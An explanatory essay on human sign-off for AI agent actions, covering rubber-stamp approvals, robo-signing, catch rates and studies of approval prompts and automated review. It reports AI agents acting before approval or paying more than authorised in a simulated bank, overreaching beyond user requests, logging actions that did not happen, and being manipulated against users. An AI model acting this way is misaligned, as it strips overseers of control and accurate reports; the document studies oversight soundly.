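# Human sign-off on AI-assisted actions: whether approvers read what they approve, and what biometric approval proves

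## What a sign-off on an AI-assisted action claims

A sign-off is a person's recorded approval of a specific action before it takes effect. Companies have long required sign-offs for large payments, and many now require them for actions that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has proposed or prepared. The person who must approve or refuse the action is the approver.

The system whose actions people approve is increasingly an AI agent. An agent uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. It may read a mailbox, look up an order, fill in a form and send a payment instruction, choosing each step based on the one before. Most of these steps have no effect outside the agent's own workspace. Before a step that does, the software can pause and show a person an approval prompt, which is a message asking whether to allow or refuse the step.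 *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) treats this prompt as the main place where a person's judgement influences the agent's work.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) explains that users cannot in practice settle every permission before a task begins, because new sub-goals come up along the way, outside conditions change, and many decisions depend on context that a fixed rule cannot capture. For example, whether an agent may safely delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on how the owner uses that folder. Builders therefore leave part of the decision to the moment of action. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and a single programming task could set off dozens of prompts.

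Whether a prompt appears at all depends on the settings. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has several permission modes. Anthropic's *permission modes* page describes a Manual mode, in which the program asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions in the person's place. Recent versions use auto mode by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Users in auto mode will see few prompts unless they write rules that force a prompt for particular actions.

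### Approving advice and approving an action

People approved computer output long before agents existed, but most of that output was advice. A program gives a loan applicant a risk score or drafts a letter, and an employee accepts or rejects it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the overseer's job in such systems as judging whether a single output was correct. Programs that write long texts or code made that job harder, since there is often no one right answer to check against. Agents also changed what the overseer has to judge. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, in a stream of steps that can run faster than anyone can review.

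An employee who accepts a bad risk score still has to act on it, and a supervisor or the applicant may object before then, whereas carelessly approving a payment moves the money. Accepting a score can also mean approving an action, even if the screen shows only the score. This happens, for example, when a bank has set up its software so that accepting the score also closes the customer's account.

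*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction in older automation research, between machines that monitor and machines that act. Automated monitoring supplies information and leaves a person to decide what to do next. Automated action goes ahead by default, so a designer has to decide whether the machine acts until someone stops it or, as with sign-off, waits until someone tells it to go ahead.

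### Where "human in the loop" comes from

Such an arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase Mitchell and colleagues trace to three fields that each gave the human a different job. In aviation, the job was to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it was to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, it was to provide feedback that could improve a model. The user of an AI agent now has all three jobs.

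The phrase "human in the loop" once described a real control loop. Wilson and colleagues point to an early drawing by the engineer Sheridan and co-workers of a remotely controlled machine, in which information flows from sensors to an operator and instructions flow back to the motors. They also cite a 1991 account of "management by consent" in the cockpit, which keeps the pilot involved by making the automation wait for agreement. The Airbus A320, for example, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Wilson and colleagues object to applying the metaphor to systems that make decisions about people, where no such return path exists and where, they argue, the phrase serves mainly to reassure. The machine-learning loop is real, but it was designed to train the model, not to provide oversight.

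The definitions closest to sign-off come from the weapons debate. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called a weapon "human-in-the-loop" if it could select targets and deliver force only with a human command, and "human-on-the-loop" if it could do so by itself while an operator watched and could override it. It also quoted a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured such weapons but warned that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a sharper version of the distinction from the researchers Baum and Laux, in which a process produces nothing without the human in the loop, while a human on the loop stands outside the process and can correct it. On this account, an approver who must pass every output is in the loop, but provides no oversight if they approve out of habit.

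### A payment of 48,000 euros

One example will serve throughout. A supplier sends a company an invoice for 48,000 euros and a message saying that its bank account has changed. An AI agent in the accounts department reads both, matches the invoice to an order, enters the new account number and prepares the payment. An approval prompt appears on the finance manager's phone. She touches the fingerprint sensor and the payment is sent. The company's records now contain her name, the time, the amount and the word "approved".

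AI agents that handle payments are already on the market. On its *AUTONOMOUS FINANCE* page, the business-software company SAP offers an agent that takes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments. In *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, the trade publication PYMNTS describes agents that validate invoices, look for early-payment discounts and put transactions in the right batch before anyone looks at them. It expects that people may come to handle only unusual cases, such as a supplier suddenly changing its bank account.

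An auditor who later finds the manager's approval in the records will normally take it to mean six things:

1. The action reached a person with authority before it took effect.
2. The approval prompt showed that person what would happen.
3. The person understood it.
4. The person had the time and the power to refuse.
5. The person was who the record says.
6. What the system executed is what the person approved.

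The record looks the same whether all six claims are true or only some are. Any one can be false while the other five are true, though in practice one false claim often makes another false.

### How each claim can fail alone

Suppose the company's rules send every payment above 40,000 euros to the finance director, but nobody entered that limit in the agent's settings, so the prompt for a larger payment goes to the manager. She reads it, understands it, is free to refuse, and approves exactly what the bank then pays, but she has no authority to approve it, so claim 1 fails. Claim 1 also fails if the agent pays at ten o'clock and the approval arrives at a quarter past, and by then she can no longer refuse the payment.

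Current agents sometimes act before they have approval. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) put four AI models to work in a simulated bank, where a simulated manager granted or denied requests through a queue. The agent itself had to check that the manager had granted a request before acting on it. On nine tasks that Rupawalla audited, the models took the financial action in 255 attempts, 31 of them without prior approval. Gemini 4 Argon accounted for twelve of the 31, Claude Opus 5.5 for eleven and GPT-6.1 Sol for eight; Grok 4.7 had none. Although these results come from a simulation, they are a good reason not to leave the check to the agent.

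Claim 2 is about what the screen shows. If the prompt reads only "Supplier payment, 1 item", the manager may still know what she is approving, but only because she phoned the supplier that morning about the new account and has the invoice on her desk. A colleague with only the same screen to go on would not know. A prompt can also describe one step accurately but leave out what that step completes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* calls the result a cumulative authorisation failure, in which each action is permissible by itself but the last one completes a sequence that the rules forbid. If the company forbids the same agent from both changing a supplier's account and paying into it, the prompts for those two steps may each look harmless when they appear on different days.

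Claim 3 can fail even when the manager has a good screen, one that shows the supplier's name, the amount, the new account number and a note that the account changed on Tuesday. She reads every line and takes the change for routine housekeeping. She does not realise that the request came in an email nobody has confirmed with the supplier, or that fraudsters pose as suppliers to get account details changed. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an agent's approver needs to understand enough to judge the step as an expert in the task would, foresee unintended results, and keep track of what the agent has already done and plans to do next, but little of the information this requires fits on a phone screen.

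A manager who understands what she is approving may still be unable to refuse. The bank's deadline may be two minutes away when checking the account would take an hour. Or the director may have promised the supplier its money today, and a refusal would only send the prompt to someone who would approve it. If she then approves a payment she would otherwise have stopped, claim 4 is false. Her own interests may also favour approval, for example if a production line is waiting for the supplier's parts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an action should not benefit from its approval, but with many agents the same user sets the task and approves the steps. Lack of time or power is one cause of rubber-stamping, which means approving without a review that could have led to a refusal.

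Claim 5 is false if the manager's deputy approves the payment on the manager's phone. The deputy has the same authority over payments and has stored a fingerprint on that phone for convenience. While the manager is at lunch, the deputy reads the prompt, telephones the supplier, finds everything in order and approves. An authorised person has properly reviewed the payment, but the company's record names the manager. This becomes a problem when an investigator asks the manager why she approved the payment and she truthfully says that she did not. Designers use the term non-repudiation for the property that nobody can credibly deny an approval they gave, and it depends on claim 5 being true.

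The agent's payment can also differ from what the manager approved. The manager approves 48,000 euros to an account ending in 17. Before paying, the agent reads another email, changes the account to one ending in 71, and pays under the existing approval. The manager did her part correctly. Rupawalla's simulation also contains failures of claim 6. In one attempt, Gemini treated a revised request as still pending and transferred $51,800 when the manager had authorised only $43,650; in another attempt at the same task, it waited for the approval. GPT-6.1 Sol made five payments that were $20.47 below the approved figure. Rupawalla counted those as failures too, because an approval covers a specific action and amount.

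European payment law already requires claims 2 and 6 to hold for remote payments. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) summarises the technical standards. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment must be specific to both, so that changing either makes the code invalid. These standards don't cover an approval to delete a database.

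### Digest, digital signature and passkey

Designers who want to secure the link between a person, an approval and an action rely on a few tools from cryptography.

A digest is a short code that a computer calculates from a record. The same record always gives the same digest, and changing a single digit of the account number gives a different one. If the company's system keeps the digest of the payment the manager approved, and compares it with a new digest calculated just before paying, it can detect a switched account. Kodathala and colleagues calculate the digest from a full description of the agent's action, including the tool, its inputs and the context. They first put the description into a standard format so that differences in layout do not change the digest.

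A digital signature is a code made with a secret key. Each secret key has a matching public key, which its owner can share freely. Anyone with the public key can check that the secret key produced this signature for this record, but can't use the public key to produce a new signature. The check identifies only the key, so the company has to establish separately that the key belongs to the finance manager and keep that information up to date.

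A passkey is a secret key held on a person's device and unlocked by a fingerprint, face check or PIN. When the manager approves the payment, the company's server sends her phone a piece of data called a challenge, and the phone signs it once her fingerprint matches. In an ordinary login, the challenge is unrelated to any payment. Kodathala and colleagues build the digest of the action into the challenge, so the same touch also signs the action. They note a limitation, which is that the component that signs the challenge does not display it, so the user sees only whatever the page shows. The manager's phone could produce a valid signature for a payment to the account ending in 71 while the screen showed her the one ending in 17.

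## How to tell a rubber stamp from a real review

An approval is a rubber stamp if the approver would have given it whatever the request contained. Suppose the finance manager had the same phone, afternoon and workload, but the new account belonged to a fraudster or the invoice matched no order. If she would still have touched the sensor, she rubber-stamped the real payment, even if nothing was wrong with it.

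Hardly anyone would approve every possible request, but an approval can be a real review for one kind of fault and a rubber stamp for another. A manager might stop a payment of 48 million euros and still let any account number through. Her review would then not catch a fraud that changes only the account number.

A rubber stamp may still satisfy a rule that only requires a person to take part in the decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets Article 22 of the EU's data protection law as such a rule, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as requiring effective oversight.

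### Approvals that only look like rubber stamps

If the manager phones the supplier, confirms that the account has changed and approves the payment, her entry in the records is identical to that of a colleague who approved without looking. Both payments are fine, but only the manager did a real review, because her call could have led her to refuse.

Reliance on a proven system is harder to classify. Checking takes time, and if errors are rare and minor enough, that time is better used elsewhere. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which a reviewer needs three minutes to check each of a draft's nine lines, or 27 minutes in all, and an error that gets through wastes ten hours. Checking every line saves time only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. Below that rate, skipping the check is sensible, provided the reviewer knows the error rate and would start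 checking again if it rose. Her signature on an unread draft still provides no new information about that draft. An accurate record would list the draft as "released unchecked under the low-risk rule".

An honest review can also miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent, which sometimes produced code with a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. In 65 of 71 such cases the participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, yet they fixed the defect in only 28. In five cases they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. Most of those who missed a defect were confident in their work. They were not rubber-stamping, since they readily spotted faults when a failed test pointed to them, but some came close by asking the agent to check its own code.

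### Foreclosure affidavits signed unread

The best-documented case of mass rubber-stamping predates AI agents and comes from US home foreclosures. In 23 states, a company generally forecloses through the courts, and one of its employees often swears in an affidavit to personal knowledge of the debt. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* (2010) reports that testimony by employees of several large mortgage companies in the summer of 2010 raised doubts about whether the signers had that knowledge.

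*Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), by the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD), defines robo-signing as signing "automatically without a due diligence review or verification of the facts". Many signers checked only that the document named them as the signer. A vice president's department looked for formatting and spelling errors, and quality control staff made sure that the name stamps were straight and legible. These checks would not have revealed an error in the debt itself.

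Many of the signers testified that they relied on a system to make sure the documents were accurate, but none could properly describe it. Their reliance was not justified, because that requires some knowledge of how well the system works. The testimony, including accounts of people signing large volumes during unrelated meetings, also proves that nobody read the documents. The volume alone would not prove this. The ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000 documents in two years, and even 78,000 allows about three minutes per document if spread evenly over working days.

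The companies replied that their problems were procedural, not substantive, and that they had not wrongly evicted anyone. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) partly supports their claim. Bank examiners reviewed about 2,800 files from 14 companies and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. But a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or had been approved for a trial change to the loan. Most of the signatures were therefore on cases with a real default, but many were still rubber stamps. A signer who looked only for her own name could not have stopped any of the wrongful foreclosures.

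### Engineers and responsible charge

American engineers face a similar problem when they put their seal on drawings that other people made. Their professional rule requires the signer to have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which a model law defines as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adds that the engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion, so reviewing finished drawings is not enough.

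NSPE's ethics board once ruled that a chief engineer had acted unethically by sealing plans he had no time to review in detail, which he did because he trusted the staff he had hired. Many engineers objected that the ruling did not fit normal practice. NSPE recounts that in a later case the board accepted engineers sealing other people's plans if they had checked them "in some detail". An engineer who has shaped a design from the start may sign the final drawing quickly because he has already dealt with his objections. A test of the signing alone would miss that earlier review.

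NSPE also describes a consultant whose firm had drawn up plans for underground pipe repairs that a public agency had chosen. He had checked the drawings against the agency's instructions but lacked the data on the pipes' condition, so he could have caught a drafting mistake but not a wrong choice of repair. The board held that he should not seal the drawings.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* considers an engineer who thoroughly checked an AI-drafted report against professional journals but gave AI-generated plans only a cursory review. The plans lacked required safety features, and the board found that he had failed to maintain responsible charge over them. He had adjusted parts of the plans to suit the site, so his review could change something and was not a pure rubber stamp by the definition used here. The professional rule is stricter than that definition.

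North Carolina's licensing board for engineers goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). It expects engineers to be able to reproduce AI output without any AI program. An approval prompt cannot ensure that involvement, because the approver may not see the action until the agent has finished preparing it.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing alone

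Suppose two reviewers each get the same 1,000 requests, 30 of which are bad. One refuses exactly those 30, and the other refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the second catches only about one bad request on average (3% of 30 is 0.9) and has about a 40% chance of catching none.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad requests caught, of 30 | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the bad requests | 97% | 30 | 0 |
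| Refuses 30 at random | 97% | about 1 | about 29 |
| Checks 100 at random and refuses the bad ones | about 99.7% | about 3 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The random refuser is also rubber-stamping, because the contents of a request don't affect the answer. The manager in the third row spot-checks one request in ten and recognises every bad one she checks. She approves a higher share of requests than the random refuser, but catches about three times as many bad ones.

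If an approver checks a random 100 of 1,000 payment requests, each of her other 900 approvals is a rubber stamp, though spot-checking can still be a reasonable policy. If she finds three bad requests in her sample, she knows something is wrong and can check the rest, provided the payments have not yet gone out. Finding none is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because if 30 of the 1,000 requests are bad, a random 100 will contain none of them about one time in 25. The company should record which requests she checked, because if all 1,000 entries read "approved", an auditor will credit her with 900 reviews that never took place.

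### Time, overrides and explanations

Very short review times are good evidence of rubber-stamping. A manager who approves a full page of payment details in two seconds has not read it. Long times are weaker evidence of a review, because she may have left the prompt open while taking a call. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though presumably some of the extra time went into repairing the code. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements, but these did not reliably distinguish the tasks where they caught the defect from those where they missed it.

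Another common measure is the share of recommendations that the approver overrides. If the AI system only ever proposes actions, this is just 100% minus the approval rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) improves on it by comparing overrides with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This comparison needs a long run of cases, because at an error rate of 3%, more than half of all batches of 20 contain no errors. Even over a long run, someone who never overrides the machine may be reviewing honestly and missing the errors. The comparison can also make a bad reviewer look good, since someone who refuses 30 of 1,000 requests at random has an override rate of 3%, the same as the error rate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes looking at the quality of overrides and at whether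 reviewers were able to change outcomes.

Asking approvers to explain a decision afterwards tests their understanding more directly. North Carolina's engineers must be able to answer questions about the decisions in their work, and according to training slides from NCDOT (2026), the state's transportation department, the engineer bears the burden of showing responsible charge. The foreclosure signers would have failed this test immediately. But someone who approved a file without reading it can study it before the interview, and someone who reviewed it carefully may have forgotten the case a month later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, which at least records the explanation when the decision is made, though a hurried approver can paste in the same sentence every time.

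### The catch rate and why records rarely contain it

The catch rate is the share of bad requests that the approver refuses. Of all these measures, only the catch rate on requests known to be bad directly tests whether the approver's answer depends on the contents, because it shows how the approver responds when the contents are bad.

It needs one companion figure, since a reviewer who refuses everything also catches everything. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, uses signal detection theory to separate how well an overseer tells bad work from good from how ready the overseer is to reject anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formula for the first quantity:

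d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

For approvals, H is the catch rate, FA is the share of good requests refused, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the bell curve. The random refuser rejects 3% of bad requests and 3% of good ones, so d′ is zero. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad requests and refuses 10% of good ones has a d′ of about 2.1.

A catch rate holds only for the kind of fault tested. In the programming experiment, participants fixed one hidden defect 8% of the time and another 75%. A low rate alone is also not enough to tell why approvers let faults through. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes error detection as identifying inadequate behaviour and then deciding whether to override it, and an approver can fail at either step. The screen may have hidden the problem, the approver may not have understood it, or she may have had no power to refuse. These are failures of claims 2,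 3 and 4 respectively.

Ordinary records show which requests the manager approved and which she refused, but calculating a catch rate also requires knowing which were bad. A wrongly approved payment may be discovered only if the supplier complains or an auditor happens to find it, and the company may never learn whether a payment she refused was bad. The foreclosure examiners had this problem. They had chosen some files because of complaints and others on their own judgement, and they could see only what the files contained. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS concluded that the review could not reliably estimate how many foreclosures should not have proceeded, and ordered the companies to hire independent firms to investigate further.

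Bad requests may also be too rare to give a useful estimate of how often the manager catches them. If a month's records contain three and she catches two, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 99%. To get a better estimate, a company has to independently recheck a large sample of requests, including some she approved, or plant errors of its own and count how many she refuses.

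## Whether people read what AI agents ask them to approve

The most direct evidence comes from a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, in which they used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment and answered its approval prompts. Once per session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was measuring their approvals. Approving the command did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

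Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of the person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other two figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
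|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the person or auto mode is enough to stop a command, the two together stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stops 89.0%, so also asking 1,053 people stops six more commands.

The testers also caught only 5.2% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Presumably the commands that auto mode missed also looked less alarming to people. A more careful reviewer who caught 80% of those 116 would still raise the combined rate to almost 98%.

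### How far the 13.6% can be trusted

About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed the same. This decline in attention as prompts repeat is known as approval fatigue. It accounts for only a small part of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. Each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If those who reached 50 prompts were the fastest clickers, the figures overstate how much any one person's attention declines.

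Each tester had only one command, so the 143 may be the one tester in seven who reads everything, or everyone may read about one prompt in seven. A company could improve matters by choosing its approvers well only in the first case.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, so d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells good commands from bad ones, can't be calculated from the study alone. If the testers refused 3% of ordinary commands, as Claude Code's users do in everyday work, d′ would be about 0.8, which is better than refusing at random but still weak.

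The setting may have made the testers careless. They were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command deleted everything. Some may have read the command, realized it was destructive and approved it anyway because the environment was disposable. But they were paid and knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The company also benefits if its agents can run longer without interruption.

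Unlike the testers, real users also know what they asked the agent to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that an earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, meaning actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which did not cover forcibly overwriting its history. The user would have known that at once if they had looked. Anthropic accepted that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

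The finance manager in the payment example might therefore do better or worse than the study's 13.6% catch rate. She knows her suppliers, is responsible for real money and may see only a few prompts a day, all of which should help her. But a fraudulent change of bank account looks just like a genuine one, whereas the testers' command was clearly dangerous. The study does show that people can approve something they have clear reason to refuse even when they know they are being observed, as most of the testers did.

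### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but they reject 39% of the task plans it asks them to approve. This comparison is more informative than the high approval rate for prompts, which proves little by itself.

Claude Code's users are clearly willing to refuse. They may find plans easier to judge than commands, since a plan describes in ordinary language what the user will get and arrives before the work starts. A command prompt is often in code and interrupts work already under way. However, rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a danger. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands are. The contrast suggests that people read plans more closely, but it doesn't show how many bad commands they approve.

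In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August, the share they refused had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users could have become less careful, the agent could have made fewer bad proposals, or newer users could have been doing different work, and approval rates can't show which.

Many actions never produce a prompt. As of June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. Many of these rules covered whole programming languages, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. When an action runs without a prompt, the first claim of a sign-off is false, because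 nobody with authority saw the action before it took effect.

Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions. It had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If a session can be flagged just for an attempt that auto mode blocked, the auto-mode group will contain many sessions in which nothing bad happened.

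### What developers say they read

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

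The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. More than three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to obtain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible strategy, because someone who skims routine requests and stops at dangerous ones does not need to read every word. But it works only if they notice the dangerous request, and in Anthropic's experiment, testers usually missed a clearly dangerous command. The survey respondents may be better at this than the testers, who were a different group, but their answers don't show that they are.

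Another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), compares approving each action with setting rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that people had explicitly approved most of the agent's overreaching actions when it asked.

Developers put effort into overseeing agents, but much of it comes before or after the agent acts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed the finished code. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. This may be partly because they gave their agents small tasks that were soon finished.

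An approval prompt appears in the middle of the work, when these developers paid least attention. This may do little harm with code, since a developer can review and reverse a change afterwards. But the finance manager cannot reverse the 48,000 euro payment once the bank has sent it.

Nor was the review afterwards always thorough. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts:

- Developers checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
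- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know themselves.

The last of these is the most worrying for sign-off, because the less an approver knows, the less they check. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Claim 3 failed here even though the developer had read what they approved. Another developer read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. The interviews covered only 17 people, mostly from one firm, so they can show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

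### Reading the work and still missing the error

The programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how far participants got in reviewing 71 cases with a hidden defect. In 40 cases, the participant checked something that the task specifically required. In 35 of those, the check produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in 30 the participant understood that evidence. Participants correctly repaired the defect in 26 of those 30 cases and in two more by other means, for a total of 28 of the 71 (39%).

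One task shows why general checking was not enough. The agent's program for adding up customers' charges ignored refunds, and running the supplied example again would not reveal this. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the total was not zero. A finance manager could miss a problem in the same way if she carefully checked the amount, invoice number and supplier's name but never thought to ask who requested the new bank account.

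Participants who knew the programming language better repaired more of the hidden defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Feedback also seems to have helped. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and their repair rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

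Seeing the agent's code fail a test may also have made participants more alert for a short time. They repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they repaired only 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. If this pattern holds up, an occasional visible failure would not keep an approver alert for long.

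These participants caught 39% of defects hidden in code, while Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the programmers judged one piece of work at a time and had to decide when it was finished, whereas the testers were answering prompts so they could get on with something else. This suggests that how a request reaches people can matter more than how hard the error is to see.

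People make similar mistakes outside programming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and asks for approval before irreversible steps. In one study, participants ran three tasks at once. One of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to a shopping basket went wrong, as did five of ten to collect recipes from a website and ten of twelve to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

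In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, but the basket contained two. The participant read the log and believed it. Reading an approval prompt carefully does not help if the prompt describes the action incorrectly, unless the approver also checks the basket.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than users of the old display were. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A clear account of the agent's steps may reassure approvers without helping them judge the result. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest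 gain in accuracy. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compares four approval screens in an experiment with 80 volunteers.

### Agents that someone has misled

In the studies so far, the error came from the agent or the experimenters. An outsider can also manipulate what an agent reads so that it works against its user. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice. In the study, 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job applicant or handling email, with an agent that had been turned against them. Only 8.6% noticed a problem, and 2.7% correctly identified it. Beforehand, three quarters had felt confident that they could spot risks from AI.

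Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios because they focused on whether the agent's procedure looked right and paid less attention to its output. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants made the same mistake when they defended wrong answers by citing a reasonable process. Expertise helped in the programming experiment, perhaps because the experts were judging the output itself. Li and colleagues found that people who were sceptical from the start and relied on their own judgement noticed more. Many security warnings made participants trust the agent more, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. The effective warnings interrupted the task and made checking easy.

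Like most approvers at work, these participants had a job to finish and no reason to suspect the agent. The low figure measures whether people notice deception on their own, so it does not show how they would respond to a prompt that asked directly about the harmful step.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closer to that situation and got a more encouraging result. They built 16 web pages with manipulative designs of the kind shoppers meet every day, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight by watching a recording. They could pause the recording, or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

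Supervision seemed to help. On ten of the 16 pages, a larger share of people avoided the manipulation when supervising the agent than when working alone. On four pages everyone avoided it in both conditions, and on two a smaller share avoided it when supervising. Tang and colleagues count 14 improvements, which is right only if the four ties are included. The largest gain was on the page with the pre-ticked box, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. On a page that pushed people to register unnecessarily, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%.

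Participants did better when supervising the agent than when working alone, but they did not understand more. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, against 59% when working alone. They looked mainly at what the agent had selected and overlooked the rest of the page, and one admitted not seeing the other products at all. They did better because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The choice of agent may also explain some of the improvement, since Tang and colleagues had picked the one that did best in an earlier round of tests.

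An approver who refuses whenever something looks odd can prevent harm without knowing exactly what is wrong. For example, a manager does not have to prove fraud before stopping a payment to a new account. But this caution also stops legitimate actions, and it fails when the agent's behaviour looks normal.

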